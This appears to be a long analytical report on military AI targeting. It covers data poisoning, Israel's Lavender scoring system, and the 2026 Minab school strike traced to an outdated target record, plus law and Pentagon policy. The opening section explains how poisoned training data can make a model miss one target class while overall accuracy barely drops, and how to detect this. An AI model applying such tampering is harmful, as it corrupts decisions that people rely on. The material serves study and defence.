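A false position signal that suddenly jumped five kilometres would fail almost any gate, but one that drifted slowly would pass, as the drifting rangefinder's readings did. Inertial navigation does not share that error because it works out a vehicle's position from the vehicle's own measured movements. It accumulates its own errors over time, so a small disagreement between the two positions may mean nothing, but a large or growing one is a reason to stop and check against a landmark.

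Tampering with training data, usually called data poisoning, corrupts a system before anyone uses it. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), published by the Israeli research institute INSS, extends the term to tampering with ready-made models and with the sources a system consults. It notes that users may never see the manipulation, only its effects on a later answer. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives the example of a surveillance model that misreads battlefield features because its terrain data were contaminated. As at Dhahran, an operator who sees an empty map has little to question.

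An overall accuracy score can hide the damage done by tampering. Suppose engineers test a model on 10,000 objects, including 50 launchers of one type, and it normally identifies 95 per cent correctly, both overall and for those launchers. If tampering makes it miss all 50 launchers, its overall score falls only to about 94.5 per cent, but a separate test of that type shows a drop from 95 per cent to zero. The test pictures must come from a source the attacker could not reach, or they may contain the same false labels.

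Agreement between two systems gives little reassurance if both learned from the same data. Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* notes that poisoned data rarely stays in a single military system, because civilian and military organisations reuse and share datasets. A reviewer who uses one system to check another therefore needs to know where each system's data came from. A forged record can be as precise and plausible as a real one, so checking the log of changes may be the quickest way to detect tampering.

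### Lavender: scoring people

Identifying a militant is harder than identifying a tank, because membership of an armed group is not visible in a picture. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers described Lavender as a system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

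The method resembled image recognition, with a person's data in place of pixels. Engineers trained the system on information about known militants, and it searched for similar features in other people, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Officers set a threshold score and treated people above it as potential targets. Lowering the threshold lengthened the list, which at one stage contained 37,000 people, as Airwars also reports.

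According to the +972 investigation, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its wide use. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. This figure is not an estimate of deaths, because many people on the list were never attacked and strikes also killed bystanders.

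Lavender could classify nearly everyone in Gaza correctly and still be wrong about 10 per cent of the people it listed. Gaza had more than two million residents, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that Lavender wrongly listed fewer than one in 500 of those who were not militants. As with the rocket launchers, the list is much less reliable than the system's overall accuracy suggests, because militants are a small minority of the population.

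The 10 per cent error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A sample check could catch these mistakes only if the checkers had better information than Lavender. If they relied on the same phone records, they may have confirmed some of the mistakes, in which case the true error rate would be higher.

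### What a 20-second check can find

One officer told the magazine that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and do dozens a day, adding nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". The check was mainly to make sure that the target was a man, for instance by listening to a recording of the person's voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Programmable Mutter quotes the investigation as saying that officers had "no requirement to thoroughly check" why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

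This check is sound as far as it goes, but it tests the person's sex, and the machine's main inference was that the person was a militant. An attribute is useful for testing an inference only if people who are wrongly listed are less likely to have it than people who are rightly listed. Take 1,000 names, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and assume that all 900 militants are men:

| Men among the 100 people wrongly listed | Mistakes the check removes | Mistakes left | Error rate after the check |
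|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 9.5% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because Lavender's mistakes were people who resembled militants. Policemen, militants' brothers and men with the same name as a militant are all men, so a check that removes women would not catch them. It would have removed about half of the mistakes if Lavender had picked them at random from the adult population. An officer could carry out the check perfectly on every name and barely change the error rate.

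Listening for a male voice would catch one kind of mistake, in which a militant's phone was now in his wife's hands. If he had given it to his son or brother, the officer would hear a male voice and approve the target. To find that error, the officer would have needed to check who was now using the phone against something other than the data that had produced the score. A recent sighting of the man or a second source on his role in the group would have been evidence about membership, but few officers could obtain either in 20 seconds.

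The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

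About a week after the investigation appeared, The Guardian reported on a recorded 2023 talk by an officer who led data science and AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described using machine learning to find members of Hamas by ranking people by their similarity to known members. He was talking about operations in 2021, so the recording does not show how the army used Lavender after October 2023, but it does make the denial that the military tried to predict membership hard to accept literally.

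The two accounts of the human check may both be partly true. A directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The +972 account rests on anonymous sources, who may have described the worst weeks or the least careful units. The Israeli military could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected. For example, if about one name in ten was wrong and reviewers had rejected only one in a hundred, they would have missed at least nine in ten of the errors.

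## The school strike at Minab, February 2026: an outdated record that nobody corrected

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles seem to have worked properly and hit the building planners had chosen. But the planners were using a record that still described the school as part of the naval base next door.

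The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its report by mid-October 2026. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the November elections. Most of the public evidence about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to protect their own organisation.

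### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was later fenced off and converted into a school, according to an Associated Press assessment of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Crust News reported that the dividing wall went up about a decade before the strike. Al Jazeera reviewed more than a decade of satellite images and found that the school had been clearly separate from the base for at least ten years.

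The change was visible from above but easy to overlook, because the school and the base still lay within one walled compound, and a new inner wall and entrance could look like ordinary building work on a military site. By 2018, however, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the investigation.

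The school was much easier to find online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents years of public material about it. Archived copies of the school's website place it next to a Guard compound, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*.

The school's location was deliberate. Shiva Amelirad, a union representative who taught in Iran for 18 years, told AP that it was one of more than 30 schools with the same name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. The pupils were still civilians, and UN investigators found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

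### From the record to the coordinates

The US military's official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees it. Entries can easily become outdated. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

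Minab was not a priority for the DIA. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the agency concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and historically paid less attention to Iran's navy. President Trump then made that navy one of the war's main targets, which made a neglected part of the list important.

Dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, guesses at how the entry survived. The whole base probably had one number in the database, with several aim points attached, including one on the building that later became the school. Planners would have copied these aim points into a contingency plan for war with Iran and stored it. Dolos is inferring this from how the system usually works, but it could explain why later reviews found nothing wrong. A reviewer who checked whether the site was still a Guard base would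 have correctly concluded that it was, even though one aim point was now on a school.

Former military leaders interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners choose well in advance. Central Command, which ran the war, maintains the list of such targets, and military lawyers review it. They would have removed the building if someone had identified it as a school, but a lawyer who sees only "naval facility" has little reason to object.

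Central Command officers created the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, according to preliminary findings summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026). Just Security adds that the officers reportedly did not check the data against current images or intelligence. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately. Press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry do not mention a commander. If the mission is right, planners had a second bad input, which may have made the old record look more credible. The two accounts are compatible, since planners who already believed the building was military would have had less reason to question the new intelligence.

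### The strike

The mission puts the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., during lessons. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit downstairs, children went to the floor above, where the second killed many of them. Just Security puts the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. and counts three hits on the compound. It reports that after the first explosion, the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called parents to collect them, and that the next missile hit that room.

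The school was hit as part of a larger attack. Both the mission and Reuters counted at least seven explosions across the school and the base, and Reuters found that they were spread along a line about 325 metres long. Within days, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested that the strike had been a precise attack on the military complex and that the school might have been hit because of outdated information.

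The mission ruled out a stray missile and concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". Al Jazeera thought the pattern pointed to deliberate targeting. The pattern shows that someone aimed at the building but not what they believed it was, because a planner with an outdated record and one who knowingly attacked a school would both have aimed at its centre.

### How many people died

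There is no final agreed count, as AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes. Almost every figure comes from Iranian officials or state media. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) also gives a count by independent investigators. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the highest total.

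| Who gives the figure | Total dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri | 156 | 120 pupils | Crust News |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Iranian authorities, in March | At least 175 | No figure | Human Rights Watch |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of them | AP |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Ali Bahreini | No total | 150 students | The Times of Israel |

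The two versions of the state-media figure share the number 168, so one of the reports may have confused the total with the number of children. The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. This does not fit early reports that called the building a girls' school and the dead mostly schoolgirls. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) adds that at least 95 people were wounded.

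### The checks before the strike

The crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had seconds or minutes to question what they saw. The school was a fixed site, and the Americans had more than six years to correct its record after one of their own analysts noticed the change.

That analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders who approved targets. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. In a letter sent to Hegseth on 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). If those reviewers worked from the same record, each review would have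 repeated the mistake.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, its age does not fully explain the error. The football pitch was visible in 2018 and the analyst saw the change in 2019, so the imagery may already have shown a school. It may also have been too blurred to show one. Even then, newer imagery would not have helped a reviewer who looked only for damage or new weapons.

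Cohen reports that the databases also contained notices that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again.

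This may be the most serious allegation, because it means that commanders could see that the data was old. But its weight depends on how many Iranian targets had warnings, and none of the sources gave CNN a number. If nearly every target had one, a commander would have learned little from it about Minab, but if only a few dozen did, those were the obvious targets to check first.

American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them.

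According to Albergotti, people usually review the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The reviewers needed to notice an anomaly before they requested the comparison, but they were unlikely to notice the new wall and entrance without comparing an old picture with a new one.

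The reviewers also had many targets to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. The Decoder reports that Maven's software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If comparing old and new pictures took 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, which 14 analysts could finish in two days of 12-hour shifts. A proper investigation of each site would take far longer, but a basic check for a school on a military base was probably feasible.

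Staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths might have insisted on such a check. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon had been moving towards a plan to prevent such deaths before Trump officials sidelined it in 2025, and experts said attacks now faced limited scrutiny beforehand. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the Pentagon's investigators listed staffing cuts among the causes.

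It is hard to tell how much the cuts mattered. The bad entry and the missed note both predate them by years, so a fully staffed office could have missed the school too. To catch the error, its staff would have needed access to the analyst's note or a habit of searching public sources, and the reports do not establish that they had either.

### Whether AI was to blame

Many people immediately suspected that AI was involved, because the military was using Maven and Anthropic's Claude model in the war. In March, House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams.

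Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike was probably the result of human error rather than new technology. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this base had been on file for years. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because software can take in far more information than people can and even an internet search turned up the school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also holds the institution responsible.

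According to September accounts of the Pentagon's unreleased review, however, investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI. According to CCTV, some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the system, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

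The March and September accounts can both be right because they address different questions. Albergotti's sources were explaining how the school got onto the target list, where people had put it long before Maven existed. The investigators were also asking why nobody removed it, and "overreliance on AI" is itself a human error. Some operators at Central Command apparently assumed that the computer would catch their mistakes, the reverse of the Patriot developers' assumption that operators would catch the computer's.

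If CCTV's account is accurate, people believed Maven checked the dates of records when it did not. That could be worse than having no software, but only if staff would otherwise have checked the dates themselves, and they might not have. The full review could settle this by reporting how planners checked old records before they had Maven, and how many of them thought the software did it for them.

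Maven may also have contributed by speeding up the work around it. Albergotti reports a concern that human reviewers will fall behind as AI compiles more targets, or will approve targets without enough time to look for civilians. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned in the same article of "short-circuiting critical human review". Albergotti goes too far, though, in suggesting that AI would have avoided the error, because software that could compare the images was available and somebody would still have had to run it.

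### What officials have said on the record

The American government has said much less in public than its officials have said in private.

| Question | On the record | From anonymous officials |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | Trump blamed Iran in March; Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile | The United States, as some in the Pentagon knew within hours |
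| Was the data out of date? | Trump called old intelligence a possible cause in July | Yes, and commanders bypassed warnings about its age |
| Did AI contribute? | Cooper said that people always make the final decision on targets | Unlikely, in March; staff relied on it too much, in September |
| When will the Pentagon publish its report? | Cooper promised to publish the findings when the inquiry was complete | Not before the November elections |

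The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* quotes Cooper's statement about AI. The statement is probably true, but it does not address the problem, because a person could have made the final decision on the school based only on the outdated record.

Trump has questioned several times whether the United States was responsible. In March, he said that the attack "was done by Iran" and suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. No American official has offered evidence that it does. In June, he said that "nobody did that on purpose", citing the investigation. In July, he told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report," and suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. Weapons specialists had already identified the munition as a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war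 known to fire them.

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. Cohen reports that analysts finished both stages of the Minab strike's assessment within a week and that the results indicated American responsibility. In the third stage, the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review.

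Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They linked it to an episode a year earlier, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job. Another official said the Pentagon's separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, replaced the third stage. The official wanted the investigation to be independent of every agency involved in the strike. This argument is reasonable because the DIA would have been examining the effects of its own bad record.

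It does not explain why Central Command restricted the findings so tightly. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If other records had the same fault, those commanders needed to know. Similarly, in 1991 the Army had data showing how long a Patriot battery could safely run but did not give its crews a usable warning.

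The investigating general submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the work as in its final stages. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). An official told CNN that the delay came from the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

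The UN mission published its own findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission also noted that credible civil society organisations thought the most likely explanation was a failure to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence. The White House and the State Department rejected the report and criticised the Human Rights Council, which had commissioned it, but AP's account of their replies includes no alternative explanation for the strike.

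### Repairing the target records

The Pentagon is developing a replacement for MIDB, called MARS, which will automate more of the updating but is years behind schedule. GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson referred only to the thoroughness of its analysts' work.

Copying an old entry into a newer database does not correct it. Linking the separate intelligence tools to the target database would do more, because anyone who opened the Minab entry could then have seen the 2019 note, though somebody would still have had to act on it. In his letter, Kaine asks how analysts report concerns about a target and what review follows, with answers due by 14 August. Those procedures matter as much as the link, because even in a linked database a note can go unanswered for years if nobody has a duty to respond.

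Some targeting experts have also proposed automatically cross-checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person for review. At Minab, this check would have been independent of the DIA's record, because the public information about the school did not come from it. The school had been online for years, so the check would have had a good chance of working, provided the map placed the school at the right building.

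Most of the flags from such a system would probably be false. Suppose a list has 10,000 records, of which 50 are now civilian sites. If the cross-check finds 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it will produce 40 correct flags and 199 false ones. At 20 minutes each, an analyst could review all 239 in about 80 hours. That is little work for finding 40 civilian sites, although the other ten would remain on the list.

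The software should not delete flagged targets by itself. Public maps contain mistakes, and an army that knew about the cross-check could register a fake school on a missile base. A person with a recent photograph could often tell whether the site is really a school.

The bypassed warnings are a harder problem for this proposal, because if commanders ignored notices that their intelligence was out of date, they could ignore a map flag as well. Like an on-the-loop check, a warning works only if somebody acts on it. A stricter design would prevent planners from creating coordinates from a flagged record until a named person had checked it against a new source. This would slow the opening of a war and could protect some real military targets for a few days, so commanders would want a way to override it. They would at least have to override it one target at a time and record the reason.

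After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Decoder sees this as a step towards the proposed fix. Such software could search for schools and clinics around every target on a list, which few human teams would have time to do. Analysts would still have to judge what it found. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

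## What law and policy require of the person who approves a strike

An officer who approves a strike based on an old record may break the law of war even after following every internal procedure. The law requires the people who plan and decide on an attack to verify the target, but it does not specify how. American policy is more detailed, but the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons contains little about the databases and software that supply targets to people.

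### The duty to verify

The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 52, attackers who doubt whether a place such as a school is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not.

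Article 52 also defines a military objective by "the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, takes this to mean that attackers have to assess what a building is now, so a record that was correct in 2012 is not enough.

The treaty does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the word meant "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, and several other states have made similar statements. An attacker's duty therefore depends on the time, staff and equipment available and on the danger of waiting. An officer on *Vincennes* could feasibly have read one number on a console. The planners of the Minab strike had far more time and could feasibly have compared old and new satellite pictures.

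In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal called the obligation to verify targets "high but not absolute". It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. On this reading, the duty starts long before anyone proposes a strike, and a neglected database counts against the commander rather than excusing a mistaken strike.

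The committee was more lenient toward individuals. In 1999, American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The committee thought it inappropriate to hold the aircrew criminally responsible, because others had given them the wrong target, or senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. That is fair to each of them, but there may be nobody to charge when an error passes through enough people.

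The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Just Security and Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a March 2026 statement on the school attack, treat the duty to verify as customary. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

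The American position differs mainly on honest mistakes. According to Just Security, international law requires that the target actually be a military objective. The United States considers an attack lawful if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed that it was. Because the belief must be reasonable, the American test also depends on how well they checked. An officer who sincerely trusts a record has a weak defence if a reasonable officer would have looked at its date.

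### Relying on a record or a recommendation

Article 57 does not mention databases or software, but Just Security argues that "everything feasible" requires at least that target data be reasonably current. It finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with that standard, because the site was fixed and public satellite images showed that it had been converted into a school. It adds that American targeting doctrine requires officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than just accept a label from a database. Central Command's officers, lawyers and commanders therefore shared responsibility for the school's label with the DIA, which supplied it. Yet target vetting is optional, which seems inconsistent with that responsibility.

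The law does not require commanders to recheck every fact personally, and none could. Whether a commander can reasonably rely on a source, including software, depends on how often the source is wrong, how old its information is and how much effort a check would take. A high confidence score from a model tested in the desert is a poor reason to skip a check in the snow. An officer who does not know where engineers tested the model cannot tell how much checking is still needed.

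Just Security warns that software that repeats an old label may give it "a false aura of analytical confidence", and concludes that a person must remain accountable for verification. Human Rights Watch says militaries should not base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. This rule would do little good if the person checked a recommendation only against the same database the software used to produce it.

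A failure to verify can be unlawful without being a war crime. Human Rights Watch says that a serious violation is a war crime if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. Just Security applies the stricter test in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. That test generally requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of it. The UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab could therefore support a war crimes charge under Human Rights Watch's test but probably not under the Rome Statute.

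Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and deliberately or through negligence failed to perform it. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, and prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence could help them do that. The report is weaker evidence of a war crime, because the warnings reportedly concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school.

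### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's requirement for human judgement does not mean that a person has to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN described the wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. It also depends on what the weapon does,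 how much time there is and how the weapon might fail. A commander might exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and make no further decision about individual targets.

The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose. They must also test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays. If these rules had applied to Patriot before 2003, officials would have had grounds to object when tests showed that the computer misclassified tracks and nobody had trained the crews to notice.

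Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before fielding:

| System | Who or what selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | Not required |
| Supervised weapon that defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attack | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Exempt |
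| Most other autonomous weapons that use lethal force | The weapon | Required |
| Cyber weapon | Varies | Outside the directive |
| Separate planning software, such as the Maven Smart System | A person, often from the software's suggestions | Outside the directive |

Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption for defensive weapons, which covers weapons that fire at objects but not weapons that select people as targets. An aircraft is an object even when people are inside it. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three airmen whose aircraft the system had classified as missiles.

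The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but the weapon must still pass a legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to oversee reviews, but no major new limits. Advocates and experts told the publication that the revision had turned a vague process into one officials could follow. A clear procedure helps prevent officials from skipping a review by accident, and it also makes it easier to get a weapon approved.

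### When software only recommends

The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator "selects" the target, even if the weapon's software finds possible targets, ranks them and points them out. Software that sends its suggestions to a planner, who then gives coordinates to a missile crew, is not part of a weapon.

The weapon used at Minab, a Tomahawk, apparently worked, so the strike would have passed a test of whether the missile reached its coordinates. The directive does not require anyone to find out how old the record behind the coordinates was, how often reviewers rejected a suggestion or how long they spent on it. Article 57 and targeting doctrine still apply to those steps, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to test the planner and the planning software together, as it would test an operator and a weapon.

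Just Security notes that in the war with Iran, AI was already advising on steps before and after aiming and firing. It is unclear how the directive would classify what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which software plans and carries out multi-step actions and presents options to commanders.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, has a similar gap. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, the attack is based on a decision that was sound when the operator made it but is now out of date.

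### Changes in 2026

The 2023 version of the directive remained in force throughout 2025. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The memo probably did not remove it from formal policy, since the advocacy group ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still described the requirement as part of the directive in June, as did Just Security in July. But because the memo puts rapid adoption first, it could still affect how officials interpret "appropriate".

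On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

Under the memorandum, the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force, but it does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with an operator on the loop could meet that definition without the operator approving anything in advance.

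Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Horowitz was the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision. But the memorandum's section on accountability deals mainly with free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, and does not specify what a commander must check before a strike. The memorandum also orders a policy on the use of AI in national security systems and standard methods for testing such AI, and these two documents may matter more for software like Maven.

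The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use" of its products. Under such terms, any minimum human role would have to come from the law or from the Pentagon's own policy.

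In its letter, ARI told the congressional armed services committees that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. Some lawmakers want Congress to address this through the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a Senate bill dated 8 June.

### Approval that is faster than authentication

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons and describes growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions".

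*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. As AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, people have less time to intervene. The witnesses' concern extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets on their own, which Directive 3000.09 regulates most closely.

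Authenticating a target, which means confirming that the system has identified it correctly, can take much longer than approving it. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour to five reviewers. If each approval takes one minute, the reviewers could approve 300 an hour. If authenticating a target takes 20 minutes, they can authenticate only 15. They must then let the other 45 wait or approve them without authentication. A commander who measures only how quickly the team approves targets would not notice that it lacks the time to authenticate them.

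The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so lawmakers did not hear the military's account of how long its reviewers take. The commission also cannot act on legislation, and a committee that writes the defence budget would be better placed to demand those figures.

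### The UN talks

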